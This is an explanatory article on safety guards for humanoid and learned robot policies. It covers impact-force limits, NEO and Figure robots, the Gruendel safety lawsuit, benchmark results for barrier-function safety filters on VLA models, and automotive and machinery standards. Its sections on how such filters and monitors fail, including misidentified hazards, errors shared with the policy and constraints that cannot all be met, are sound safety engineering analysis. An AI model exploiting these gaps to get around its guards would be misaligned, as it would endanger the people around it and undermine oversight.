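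A safety-certified motor drive, the electronics that feed current to a motor, is harder to bypass. It measures the motor's speed with its own monitored circuits and cuts the torque if the speed exceeds the limit, whatever the main computer commands. A humanoid has to keep its balance when the torque is cut, which was also the difficulty with stopping Digit.

The drives monitor individual joints, but the contact limits apply to the part of the robot that hits someone. A shoulder turning at one radian per second moves a hand 0.6 m away at 0.6 m/s, just inside the chest limit in the example. If the elbow, 0.3 m from the hand, also turns at that rate, the hand reaches 0.9 m/s, and walking adds more. So either each joint must move very slowly, or a safety controller must combine the readings from all of them.

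The last option is to build a body that can't hit hard at ordinary speeds. This depends on the gearing as well as the weight, because a gearbox multiplies the inertia of the motor's spinning rotor by the square of the gear ratio. With a ratio of 100, a small rotor with an inertia of 0.0001 kg·m² has the effect of 4 kg at a hand half a metre from the joint. With a ratio of 10, the effect is only 40 grams. A low ratio also makes the joint easy to push back by hand, but the motor has to produce more torque by itself.

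### NEO's soft body

1X relies heavily on this last option for NEO, the home humanoid it put on sale in October 2025 for $20,000. NEO's motors pull on tendons, so its joints don't need the stiff, heavy gearing that many robots use. A soft polymer lattice covers the body. 1X lists NEO's weight as 66 pounds (30 kg), about half that of Figure 03.

In the formula, a soft cover acts as a second spring in series with the body. If the cover were as stiff as a chest, the combined stiffness would be half that of the chest alone, and the speed limit for a 10 kg arm would rise from 0.63 to 0.89 m/s. The cover would have to compress by 1.1 cm, so a thinner one would compress fully and the hard parts beneath it would hit the person.

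Low total weight raises the permitted speed only modestly. If an unpadded NEO hit someone's chest with its full 30 kg, the permitted speed would be 0.43 m/s, compared with 0.36 m/s for a 61 kg robot. Most of the gain in permitted speed has to come from light arms and soft surfaces.

Neither of them limits the force of a slow squeeze. 1X has advertised that NEO can lift 154 pounds (70 kg), which takes a force of nearly 690 N. If two arms share that force, each still exerts about two and a half times the clamping limit for a chest. A NEO that trapped somebody against a worktop could exceed the limit at very low speed, and only its software or motor electronics could prevent it. 1X calls the tendon drive inherently safe, which is reasonable for collisions but overstates the safety of a robot this strong.

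The physics behind NEO's design is sound, and a light, padded robot will almost certainly hurt less than a heavy one with a hard shell. NEO's weight is easy to check, but checking the claim about safe contact takes an instrumented impact test, repeated for the hands, elbows and head. 1X does not seem to have published one, so the public has no figure in newtons for the force of contact. It would also help to know whether the motor limits are certified.

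### The Gruendel lawsuit

Figure's dispute with Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, is partly about measurements of this sort. In early 2025 the company announced a Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety under Gruendel, who had worked on robot safety at Amazon. Digital Watch's *Figure AI tackles workplace safety for robots* reported that the centre would test robots' stability, navigation and ability to detect humans. Figure dismissed Gruendel that September. On 21 November he sued in federal court in California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

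Gruendel says he ran impact tests on Figure 02, the model before the current one, and found that it moved at "super-human speed" and hit with twenty times the force at which pain begins. Landymore reports in *Whistleblower Says He Was Fired for Warning Execs* that Gruendel estimated this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. Gruendel also says that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the steel door, and that another robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head.

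Gruendel also alleges that Figure cancelled certification for the emergency stop and removed a physical safety feature because an engineer disliked its appearance, according to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a summary of the complaint. Employees allegedly stood near the robots without barriers or dependable stop controls, and the robots could not reliably detect people. Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025) reports a further allegation that the company "gutted" a safety plan in the same month that it closed a funding round with investors who had seen the plan.

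Figure denies all this. A spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and called the allegations "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Gruendel says Figure attributed his dismissal at the time to a change in business direction, a few weeks after giving him a favourable review and a raise. No claim in the case had been tested at trial by early December 2026, according to Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026).

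The impact figure is hard to interpret without knowing which body region's threshold Gruendel used. In the formula, force rises in proportion to speed. If he meant the chest limit for impacts, a 10 kg arm would need to move at 12.5 m/s to reach twenty times that force, which is very fast for a robot. If he meant the forehead, whose clamping limit is 130 N, about 3.8 m/s would be enough, since a skull is much stiffer than a chest. A fast arm could plausibly reach that speed. The calculation makes the allegation believable but doesn't show that the tests were sound.

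Even if the number is right, it describes what Figure 02 could do when the testers let it move fast, and the robot may have had lower limits in normal use. The refrigerator incident, if it happened as he describes, is therefore the more worrying allegation. Limits matter most during a malfunction, and in this one either no limit applied or it was far too high to protect a person. A speed limit in the motor drives might have helped, but a certified emergency stop probably would not have, because a punch is over before anybody can reach a button.

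A verdict in Gruendel's lawsuit might not settle whether the robots were dangerous. He is suing for retaliation and wrongful termination, and DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) explains that California law protects employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a violation. He could therefore win without proving that the robots were dangerous, or lose even if his measurements were correct because the court accepts Figure's reason for dismissing him. Retesting the robots would also be difficult because Figure melted down most of its Figure 02s in September 2026, reportedly to protect their hardware design.

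### What Figure has published since

Figure introduced Figure 03 in October 2025, a month after it dismissed Gruendel. The robot has soft materials over parts of its body, washable textiles and a better-protected battery. Its fingertips can sense a force equal to the weight of 3 grams. This helps the robot handle fragile objects, but the fingertip sensors can't detect its elbow hitting someone, and they limit force only if a controller acts on their signal. Figure has not published contact forces for the new robot, so outsiders can't tell whether it hits less hard than the old one.

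Figure 03 runs on Helix, Figure's VLA model. According to Sacra, Helix uses one chip for planning and another for the fast control loop, and the robot stops to ask for clarification when it is uncertain. This sensible behaviour is part of the policy rather than a guard around it, so the robot won't ask if the policy confidently mistakes a toddler's arm for a toy.

In January 2026 Figure extended Helix to control the robot's whole body. A separate safety layer is now more important because the same learned system helps the robot both reach for a cup and stay upright. Figure may have a safety controller like the one in Digit, but it has not described one in comparable detail.

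In September 2026 Figure said that Helix version 2.5 had completed 237 of 420 chore trials, about 56 per cent, in 30 homes where it had not trained. Modern Robotics points out that nobody outside the company has tested its home demonstrations. The trials are also too few to establish safety. Even if the robot hurt nobody in all 420, the true injury rate could be as high as 0.7 per cent per trial, or one in 140, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A household that gave the robot three chores a day would reach 140 chores in under seven weeks.

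Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, says the company will sell to consumers only once it has proven safety and reliability. He has not said what would count as proof. Published impact tests on Figure 03, with its motors at full power and its software limits switched off, would be a good start, because they would show how much protection remains when the software fails.

### Remote human operators

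1X employees remotely guide NEO through some chores that its policy can't yet do. In this "Expert Mode", the employee wears a virtual-reality headset and sees through the robot's cameras. 1X says that owners have to approve these sessions and can mark areas of the home as off limits. When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried NEO before its launch, an operator controlled it for the tasks she saw. She therefore saw what the robot's body could do, but got little evidence about its learned policy.

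A remote operator can judge what an action means, which force limits don't account for, but is poorly placed to prevent collisions. If video delay and the operator's reaction time add up to half a second, an arm moving at 1 m/s travels 50 cm before any correction reaches it. The operator also sees only what the cameras show and can make mistakes, as Waymo's remote agent did about the school bus in Austin.

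At Figure, operators contribute mainly before the robot is deployed. Sacra lists remote-control demonstrations among the data Helix learns from, along with logs from working robots and internet video of everyday tasks. The policy may learn the demonstrators' care around other people, but also their speed. Someone who flicks a cupboard door shut moves a hand faster than the chest limit allows, but does no harm because they can see that nobody is in the way. A robot that copies the movement without checking for people needs a speed limit that always applies.

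The same limit should apply when a human operator controls NEO. If Expert Mode let the operator move the arms faster than the policy may, the household would be less protected during those sessions. Padding and light arms avoid this problem because they soften an impact equally whether the operator or the policy caused it.

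## Experiments with safety filters on robot models

Companies publish little about how well their guards work. Academic researchers can measure this by running one policy on the same tasks with and without a guard. Since December 2025, several groups have done this with safety filters on VLA models. In simulation, the filters prevent most collisions, but on some tasks they make the robot noticeably worse at the task itself.

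### Control barrier functions

These filters use a control barrier function, h, which assigns a number to each state of the robot and its surroundings. The number is positive when the state is safe and zero at the edge of safety. At every step, the filter looks for the command closest to the policy's that keeps h from falling too fast:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h

Here u_policy is the policy's command, u is the command the robot will execute, dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under u, and α is a positive constant the engineers choose.

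Suppose an arm must stay at least 0.10 m from a glass, so h = distance − 0.10 m, and α is 2 per second. The filter then limits the arm's approach speed to 2h per second. At 0.30 m from the glass, h is 0.20 m and the limit is 0.4 m/s, so the filter cuts a command of 0.6 m/s to 0.4 m/s. The limit falls to 0.2 m/s at 0.20 m and to zero at 0.10 m. Because the limit shrinks with h, h never reaches zero. If the arm starts 0.30 m away, h is still at least 0.20·e^(−2t) m after t seconds, which is 2.7 cm after one second.

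The limit applies only to motion towards the glass. If the policy commands 0.6 m/s towards the glass and 0.3 m/s to the side, the sideways part passes unchanged and the arm tends to slide past. If the command points straight at the glass, the arm has no sideways motion and slows to a stop in front of it.

The constant α determines how late the filter acts. A command of 0.6 m/s first reaches the limit 0.40 m from the glass with α = 2, and 0.16 m from it with α = 10. The higher value lets the policy run unchanged for longer, but the arm then has to brake at 6 m/s² instead of 1.2 m/s², and the guarantee fails if its motors can't brake that hard. The same tradeoff applies when setting how early a Simplex monitor switches to the fallback.

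### Results in simulation

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a filter of this kind, called AEGIS, and a benchmark to test it on, SafeLIBERO. SafeLIBERO adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which the arm rarely bumps into anything. The obstacle stands close to the object the arm has to pick up in half of the 32 scenarios, and blocks the arm's path in the other half. Each scenario has 50 episodes with different object positions, 1,600 in all.

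The policy, π0.5, hit the obstacle in 82.9 per cent of episodes by itself and in 31.1 per cent with AEGIS. The first figure is high because the researchers put the obstacle where the arm was likely to go, so it isn't an estimate of how often π0.5 would hit things in an ordinary kitchen.

AEGIS protects only the gripper, and only from an obstacle that doesn't move. Two later filters protect more of the robot. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids (stretched spheres) and tracks the obstacle as it moves. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) protects the whole arm and anything it is holding. It computes h by solving Poisson's equation over the free space around the robot, which makes h zero on every obstacle's surface and positive everywhere between obstacles, whatever their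 shapes.

Other researchers changed where the filter gets its information or when it acts. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy's internal state to identify the object the robot is reaching for, and treats everything else as an obstacle. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) corrects the motion while the policy is still generating it.

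All five tested their filters on π0.5. The percentages are shares of episodes, first without the filter and then with it.

| Filter | Obstacle | Episodes | Collisions | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, Hu and colleagues | Still | 1,600 | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Correction during generation, English and colleagues | Still | 1,600 | 81.3% → 17.2% | 50.9% → 81.6% |
| Whole arm and held object, Wilkinson and colleagues | Still | 1,600 | 76.9% → 8.8% | 49.1% → 55.5% |
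| Policy's own attention, Park and colleagues | Moving | 800 | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% |
| Gripper, wrist and forearm, Agarwal | Mostly moving | 3,744 | 65.6% → 27.3% | 62.9% → 61.4% |

The groups count collisions slightly differently, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows. SafeLIBERO's own test is strict and counts an obstacle as hit if it moves more than 1 mm. But most unfiltered collisions moved the obstacle much further. In Agarwal's tests with still obstacles, the median was nearly 15 cm. The collisions that still happened with the filter pushed the obstacle about 3 cm.

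### Why task success rises or falls

A SafeLIBERO episode continues after a collision, so a robot that knocks over a bottle and then puts the bowl on the plate as instructed still counts as successful. A filter can therefore raise the success rate only where collisions interfere with the task, which they often do. Hu and colleagues saw π0.5 knock over obstacles that then hid the object it had to pick up. On one of the four groups of tasks, AEGIS cut the collision rate from 80 to 23.5 per cent, and the success rate rose from 60 to 82.8 per cent.

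In other tasks, the policy can succeed by pushing through the obstacle. In the group of tasks that vary the object to be picked up, Wilkinson and colleagues found that unfiltered π0.5 succeeded in 49.5 per cent of episodes, but in only 20.8 per cent did it succeed without a collision. With their filter, overall success fell to 39 per cent, but collision-free success rose to 38.2 per cent. The filter therefore removed nearly all the successes that involved a collision and almost doubled those that didn't. The owner may see the lower overall success rate as a loss if the obstacle is a milk carton, but nobody would if it were a person's hand.

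Preventing more collisions doesn't necessarily mean that the robot completes more tasks safely. Wilkinson and colleagues also ran AEGIS under their own test conditions, and the robot collided in 27 per cent of episodes with AEGIS, compared with 8.8 per cent with their filter. Yet it finished the task without a collision in 54.4 per cent of episodes with AEGIS and 52.1 per cent with their filter, a difference within the margin of error. Their filter's lower collision rate came with more episodes in which the robot neither collided nor finished the task, which made up 39 per cent of episodes with their filter, 19 per cent with AEGIS and 5 per cent with no filter.

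An unfinished job is usually a smaller problem than a broken glass. But a household whose robot abandons two in five jobs will look for a way to loosen the filter, much as NVIDIA's blueprint mutes a forklift's safety response when it is too cautious.

Some episodes go unfinished because the policy and the filter conflict over an object. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the policy, after the filter has moved the robot off its path, trying to pick up something the filter blocks it from touching. Both then keep repeating the same actions. Other unfinished episodes need a long detour, perhaps lifting a carton over a bottle and lowering it on the far side. A filter that only adjusts the next command can't plan that detour, and the policy doesn't try to.

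### Pushing the policy into unfamiliar situations

A policy trained by imitation is trained only on positions its demonstrators passed through. When a filter lifts the gripper over an obstacle, the next camera image may come from a height that was rare in the training data, and the policy may then give a poor command. Hu and colleagues observed this with AEGIS when the robot avoided the obstacle, then behaved erratically and never got back to its target.

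This can happen more often on long tasks, since the arm may pass the obstacle several times. On the longest tasks, AEGIS reduced collisions from 83.5 to 40.2 per cent but also lowered success from 54.3 to 46.3 per cent. However, the whole-arm filter of Wilkinson and colleagues raised success on the same group of tasks from 39.5 to 53 per cent.

Agarwal's filter corrected the arm's motion in about a quarter of all control steps. The policy plans ten actions at a time and can't respond to these corrections until it plans the next ten.

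English and colleagues try to solve this problem by letting the policy react to the filter. π0.5 produces its ten actions by refining random noise in ten rounds. After each round, their filter predicts where the gripper would go, checks each of those positions and applies the smallest correction that keeps them safe. The next round starts from the corrected motion, so the model can adapt the rest of the movement to the detour. The filter can also spread a small correction over several early actions instead of making a sharp one beside the obstacle.

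On the longest tasks, this method succeeded in 76.8 per cent of episodes, compared with 43.8 per cent for a version of AEGIS that moves the gripper without turning it. The comparison favours the newer method, which received the obstacles' exact positions from the simulator, while AEGIS had to find them in camera images. The AEGIS results are those its developers had published. But collision rates on these tasks were similar, at 17.5 and 20.4 per cent of episodes, so better information probably explains only part of the 33-point gap in success. A drawback of the newer method is that its filter is built into the policy, so it needs access to the model's internal steps and works only with models that generate motion in this way.

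A filter can also correct a whole segment of motion after the policy generates it. Cui and colleagues do this in *LIBERO-Safety* because correcting each action separately can make the arm jerk. Their filter adjusts all the actions in the segment together and penalizes abrupt changes between consecutive actions.

Checking whole segments makes the filter slower to detect changes. At SafeLIBERO's 20 steps a second, ten actions take half a second, long enough for someone to reach into the arm's path. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore treat the policy's segment only as a path to follow. On their physical robot, the filter recalculates joint speeds 150 times a second.

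### When no command is allowed

Sometimes no command satisfies all the constraints. Suppose the glass in the earlier example, with h = 0.20 m, is replaced by a hand moving towards the arm at 0.5 m/s. The gap may shrink at no more than 0.4 m/s, so the arm has to retreat at 0.1 m/s or faster. If there is also a shelf behind the arm, with a remaining margin of 0.03 m, the arm may back towards it at no more than 0.06 m/s, which is too slow to meet the constraint for the hand.

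The robot's next action depends on an easily overlooked design choice. Agarwal's filter records the problem and lets the policy's original command through, so it gives no protection in the tightest situations. Park and colleagues' filter triggers an emergency stop. In the example, the hand would still hit the arm, but the arm would not be moving towards it.

Cui and colleagues let the filter violate the constraint but penalise violations. They add a slack term, ξ, to the amount by which h may fall, and add a multiple of ξ to the quantity the filter minimises. The filter can then always find a solution, which in the example would be a retreat that cuts into both margins. This is a sensible compromise, but the safety guarantee no longer holds because h can now fall below zero.

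*Caging Vision-Language Navigation for Legged Robots via Barrier-Certified Safety Architecture* (Kulkarni, Katragadda and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem for walking robots by ensuring that one permitted command always exists. A vision-language model proposes simple moves, such as turning 15 degrees or walking 25 cm. A planner then samples many ways of carrying out the move and executes the first command of the best one that passes the barrier check at every predicted step. If none passes, the robot stands still, which always passes the check because it leaves h unchanged.

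That proof assumes that the robot follows its commands exactly, including a command to stop instantly, and that the obstacle map is correct and nothing on it moves. A humanoid in mid-stride needs time to stop, and a person can walk into a robot that is standing still. Within those limits, the design has a fallback that its developers have shown to be safe, which most of the arm filters lack.

### Obstacles that move

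The filter's calculation is fast. Hu and colleagues measured about 0.4 milliseconds per step on a powerful graphics card, and Agarwal measured about 2 milliseconds on a laptop's processor. Finding the obstacle takes far longer. On the same laptop, a vision-language model took 1.1 seconds to name the hazard and a detector took another 0.46 seconds to locate it, so AEGIS looks for the obstacle only once, at the start of the episode.

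If an obstacle moves after the filter has recorded its position, the filter steers the robot away from the wrong place. Park and colleagues tested this with obstacles that slid into the robot's way over 1.5 seconds. With a filter that had each obstacle's exact starting position but never updated it, the robot still collided in 70.8 per cent of episodes, only slightly less than the 76.3 per cent with no filter. Updating the positions at every step reduced the rate to 26.9 per cent. Their system takes 49.3 of the 50 milliseconds available for each step on a workstation with two high-end graphics cards, so a slower computer might not keep up.

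Agarwal uses a quicker method, optical flow, which estimates movement from how small patches of the image shift between frames. An update takes about 3 milliseconds. In tests where the obstacle slid 30 cm during the episode, the unfiltered policy collided in 46 per cent of episodes. A filter that treated the obstacle's position as fixed reduced this to 30.3 per cent, and tracking the obstacle reduced it to 22.4 per cent.

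The collision rate also depends on which parts of the robot the filter covers. In Agarwal's experiments with stationary obstacles, covering the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper lowered the rate from 31.3 to 25.2 per cent. The difference was larger in Wilkinson and colleagues' experiments, where the rate was 23.3 per cent when the filter covered only the arm and 8.8 per cent when it also covered the object being carried.

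### Tests on physical robots

There is much less evidence from real robots. Agarwal ran a small desktop arm through four tasks, such as putting a sugar cube in a cup, with a bottle or box in the way. The arm touched the obstacle in 11 of 16 episodes without the filter and in 3 of 16 with it. If the episodes were independent, chance would produce a gap this large only about 1 per cent of the time. The filter therefore very likely reduces contact with obstacles on this arm, but how well it works is uncertain, since 3 in 16 is compatible with a true contact rate between 4 and 46 per cent. The arm completed 13 placements without the filter and 11 with it, too small a difference to show whether the filter affects task completion.

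Other groups present their physical tests as demonstrations. Hu and colleagues show a full-size arm hitting obstacles under π0.5 and steering around them with AEGIS. Cui and colleagues had the policy π0 move a bowl to a plate with a fragile bottle in between. The arm knocked the bottle over without the filter and went around it with the filter on.

Wilkinson and colleagues ran the most demanding test. They trained π0.5 on 430 demonstrations of putting a banana in a bowl, none of which included obstacles. With the filter on, the arm completed the task twice in one continuous run while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way, and h stayed above zero throughout. The run shows that the system can work at full speed with real sensors, but it doesn't show how often the system would fail.

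### Where the filter learns what to avoid

The mathematics guarantees that h stays positive, but what h measures must be defined separately. In AEGIS, a vision-language model uses the instruction and the scene to identify the single object most likely to be in the way. A detector locates that object in the image, depth cameras produce a point cloud of it, and the software fits an ellipsoid around the points. The proof that the gripper won't hit the obstacle assumes that all of these steps were done correctly.

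The model may name the wrong object, and because it names only one, the filter ignores everything else on the table. The software also discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre to remove stray measurements, but on a tall bottle, some of those points may belong to the neck.

In Agarwal's tests, the naming step usually worked. Replacing a correct description of the hazard with the model's own left the overall collision rate unchanged. But in six of 624 episodes, the model produced the same plausible, wrong phrase, and the filter kept the arm away from the wrong object. In such cases the filter reports no fault, and h stays well above zero while the arm hits the object it was supposed to avoid.

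Later results suggest that perception is only part of the reason AEGIS fails to prevent some collisions, although Hu and colleagues blame it for most of them. When Agarwal gave the filter the obstacle's exact shape and movement, collisions in the 30 cm test fell only from 22.4 to 18.4 per cent. English and colleagues also used exact positions and still had collisions in 17.2 per cent of episodes. Both filters have limits that better cameras would not fix. The filter used by English and colleagues doesn't cover the arm behind the gripper, Agarwal's leaves out the elbow and upper arm, and both rely on simplified models of how the arm responds to a command.

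Park and colleagues identify hazards without an outside model. Inside a VLA model, components called attention heads determine which parts of the image influence each action. They found one head in π0.5 that consistently points to the object the policy is about to approach. Reading this head takes less than a millisecond. The safety filter removes that object from its list of obstacles and keeps the arm away from all the others. If no object clearly stands out, the filter treats the whole scene as off limits.

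This has an advantage over AEGIS because nobody has to predict which object is dangerous. But the filter gets its exception from the policy it is supposed to check, so the two can share errors, as Waymo's driving model and validation layer might. If the policy reaches for the wrong object, as some policies did in the tests by Cui and colleagues, the attention head will probably point to that object too, and the filter will allow the contact.

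The signal also seems to be weaker when the policy fails. In 80 episodes of long tasks, Park and colleagues measured how strongly the head focused on the correct object early on. In a random pair of one successful and one failed episode, the focus would be stronger in the successful one 89 per cent of the time. The researchers see this as a possible early warning of failure, and it could well be one. But it also means that the filter has its worst information about the target when the policy is most likely to go wrong.

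Wilkinson and colleagues rely least on learned perception. Their physical robot uses two lidars and two stereo cameras to map occupied space, and the filter keeps the arm away from everything on the map. The banana and the bowl are exceptions. A learned detector draws a box around each, and the software clears the contents of those boxes from the map so that the arm can reach in. The software might therefore also clear a child's hand if it were inside the banana's box.

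A walking robot that only has to cross a room can treat every surface as an obstacle, as the one built by Kulkarni and colleagues does, so its barrier check does not need to identify objects. An arm has to touch things, so its filter needs a way to determine which contacts to allow. In the arm filters that work from camera images, a learned model determines this, and in AEGIS that model uses knowledge from pretraining. The barrier function then enforces the model's decision exactly, even when that decision is wrong.

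## Standards and law as a reason for guards

Standards or laws require some of the guards on cars and factory robots, so companies that sell these machines often can't switch the guards off as researchers could when testing safety filters. The presence of a guard doesn't necessarily mean that the maker distrusts its model, because a maker with complete faith in its model would still have to fit many of the same parts.

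### Guards around hand-written software

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires an emergency stop on almost every machine. It exempts hand-held tools and machines that a stop would not make safer. The rule also applies to machines without AI, such as a factory press.

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, called for independent checks when carmakers still wrote their control software by hand. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reproduces the standard's list of ways to detect software errors, which include checking that inputs and outputs stay within a set range, monitoring the program with an external device, and running a second program of a different design. At ASIL D, the strictest integrity level, the standard highly recommends independent parallel redundancy, according to *An Analysis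 of ISO 26262* (2017). *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes safety monitors as common in aircraft, railways and nuclear plants.

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), an identical edition of the international report ISO/IEC TR 5469, describes how the focus of safety engineering changed. The field first dealt with hardware that breaks at random. Once software took over safety functions, the focus moved to systematic failures, which come from engineers' own design mistakes. Running two copies of a program doesn't help against a bug, because both copies contain it, but a guard with a different design may well catch the error. Such guards also suit learned policies, because a network's tendency to misread a row of cones is a systematic failure too.

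Robot makers also separate safety from navigation. Nathan Bivans of FORT Robotics, which sells robot safety systems, calls this "already common practice" in Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*. Digit's safety controller, for example, is partly meant to catch ordinary software bugs.

### Dividing an ASIL D requirement

ISO 26262 also gives carmakers a practical reason to put a conventional guard around a driving model. It lets them divide a strict safety requirement so that they rely only on the guard to meet it.

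Suppose a driverless car might accelerate into the back of a queue on a motorway. Engineers rate the hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in such a situation, and whether anyone could prevent the harm. The crash could kill, motorway traffic is common, and nobody on board is driving, so the hazard gets the worst rating on all three, which is the only combination that leads to ASIL D. In a supervised car, the level falls to ASIL C if at least 90 per cent of drivers would prevent the crash, and to ASIL B if at least 99 per cent would. The standard therefore counts the driver as a safeguard, much as Tesla's safety argument does.

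The safety goal is that the car must not drive into a vehicle ahead. Every requirement derived from this goal inherits ASIL D, including any requirement on the driving model. ASIL D calls for checking each software unit against a detailed specification, but nobody has a specification for each part of a network with billions of parameters.

Engineers can solve this problem with ASIL decomposition, which replaces one requirement with two redundant ones, each sufficient to achieve the goal by itself (*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, 2018). The standard allows three divisions of an ASIL D requirement. The letter in brackets is the original level, and QM (quality management) means ordinary careful development without special safety measures.

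| Driving model | Guard | Who carries the safety credit |
|---|---|---|
| QM(D) | ASIL D(D) | The guard alone |
| ASIL A(D) | ASIL C(D) | Mostly the guard |
| ASIL B(D) | ASIL B(D) | Both equally |

With the division in the top row, the example works out as follows.

1. The driving model has to propose trajectories that keep a safe gap. Its requirement is QM(D).
2. The guard has to compare each trajectory with the minimum gap, using a rule such as Mobileye's, and brake if the gap is too small. Its requirement is ASIL D(D).
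3. Whatever the guard needs for this job also inherits ASIL D, including the sensor that measures the gap, the computer and the brakes.

The third step is often the hardest. If the guard relies on a neural network to find the vehicle ahead, the ASIL D requirement has only moved from one network to another. Radar can measure distance and speed without a network, so detecting a vehicle ahead is easier than detecting a closed lane. The fallback is also harder to build for a driverless car. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* points out that the standard rests on an unstated assumption that a vehicle becomes safe when a faulty function switches off, whereas a driverless car has to keep driving until it can stop safely.

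The division is valid only if the model and the guard are sufficiently independent. No single fault or event may disable both, and a failure in the model must not spread to the guard. Engineers have to check for both problems in what exida, a safety certification company, calls a dependent failure analysis. If they can't establish independence, both parts keep the original ASIL D, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019). NVIDIA's operating system can keep a failure from spreading, but NVIDIA's two driving programs still share sensors. Waymo's model and validation layer might also have trouble meeting this requirement because they share a decoder.

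Even a company that considered its model the best driver available would lack ASIL D evidence for it, so it would assign the model QM(D). It might also choose QM(D) for a hand-written planner, because certifying a small guard costs less than certifying a million lines of code.

### Standards written for AI

ISO 26262 deals with faults, but a driving model can cause a crash when nothing is faulty. Waymo's cars, for example, drove into closed lanes with no reported sensor or computer faults. ISO 21448 covers this kind of harm, in which a function performs as designed but not well enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from December 2024, as tailoring and extending both standards for AI.

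| Document | Status | Subject | May a learned component carry safety credit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Published | Car functions that fall short without a fault | Yes, if the maker shows that no unreasonable risk remains |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published | AI in road vehicles | Yes, with a safety argument for the particular project |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published, guidance only | AI and safety functions in any industry | Yes for some kinds of AI |
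| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | In preparation | Requirements on the same subject | The draft scope includes it |

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers both AI that performs a function, such as driving, and AI that serves as a safety mechanism, including an AI-based guard like Waymo's. But its introduction states that detailed requirements are not possible because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly. Each maker has to build its own argument and persuade an assessor that the evidence is good enough.

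TR 5469 is more specific about which AI can be credited with reducing risk. It puts AI in Class I if engineers can develop and review it under existing safety standards, in Class II if they also need other available methods, and in Class III if no known set of methods would reduce the risk enough. According to the report, deep learning models will probably fall mostly into Class II or III. The report doesn't classify particular products, but a person detector with one narrow task and a measurable error rate could plausibly be Class II. A VLA model that accepts any instruction looks much more like Class III.

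AI in Class I or II can form part of a safety function. For Class III, the report allows only Usage Level D, where the AI is separated well enough to have no effect on the safety function. In practice, this means building the safety function from other components and protecting it from the model.

Even a good guard may not achieve that separation, because AI that changes how often a safety function has to act belongs to Usage Level C, and a driving policy normally does change this. Suppose a guard fails once in 10,000 demands and the policy proposes something dangerous once in 100 hours. The car then has one unprevented dangerous event per million hours. If a retrained policy proposes something dangerous every hour, the rate rises to one per 10,000 hours with the same guard. The safety case therefore relies on the model unless the guard would be adequate however often the model erred.

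TS 22440 is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. Its scope covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, which gives examples, closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. NVIDIA leads the group writing the specification, and Agility contributes to it. Both know the subject well, but they also want to certify learned person detection, so they would benefit from a workable route to certification.

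### The missing standard for walking robots

Walking robots like Digit have no safety standard of their own yet. According to the proposal for one on the website of the trade association MTA, the standards for industrial robots leave out the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes machines that balance actively, and the standard for service robots doesn't cover factories.

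ISO 25785-1 is supposed to fill this gap. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* lists it as a committee draft, an early stage at which national bodies still comment on the text. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (September 2026) reported that it had no publication date. The draft covers robots that need active control to stay balanced, in workplaces closed to the public, so it excludes home robots such as NEO and Figure 03. It also excludes the hazards of dangerous loads such as acids, so it would do little to make a robot carrying a cup of bleach safer.

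Until ISO 25785-1 is published, makers have more freedom to choose their guards, and their choices might reflect more of their own judgement. However, Agility is helping to write the standard and may already be building what it expects the final version to require.

### The Machinery Regulation from January 2027

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It excludes cars. It also excludes household appliances that certain other EU laws cover, so whether it applies to a home humanoid may depend on whether authorities count the robot as an appliance.

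Some of its requirements apply to all control systems, regardless of who or what wrote the software. Errors in the control logic and lost connections must not lead to hazardous situations. An emergency stop must not create additional risks. Where necessary, it must also trigger protective movements, which suits a robot that has to sit down before it loses power. The emergency stop must back up other safeguards, not replace them.

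The regulation adds requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with varying levels of autonomy:

- The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- Software-based safety systems must allow recording of data on their safety decisions, and the maker must ensure that the data lasts for a year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe.

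A conventional guard can enforce the limit on movement space by checking the robot's position. The limit on the task is less useful against semantic harm, because a robot that hands a child a cup of bleach may still be doing its defined task of fetching cups.

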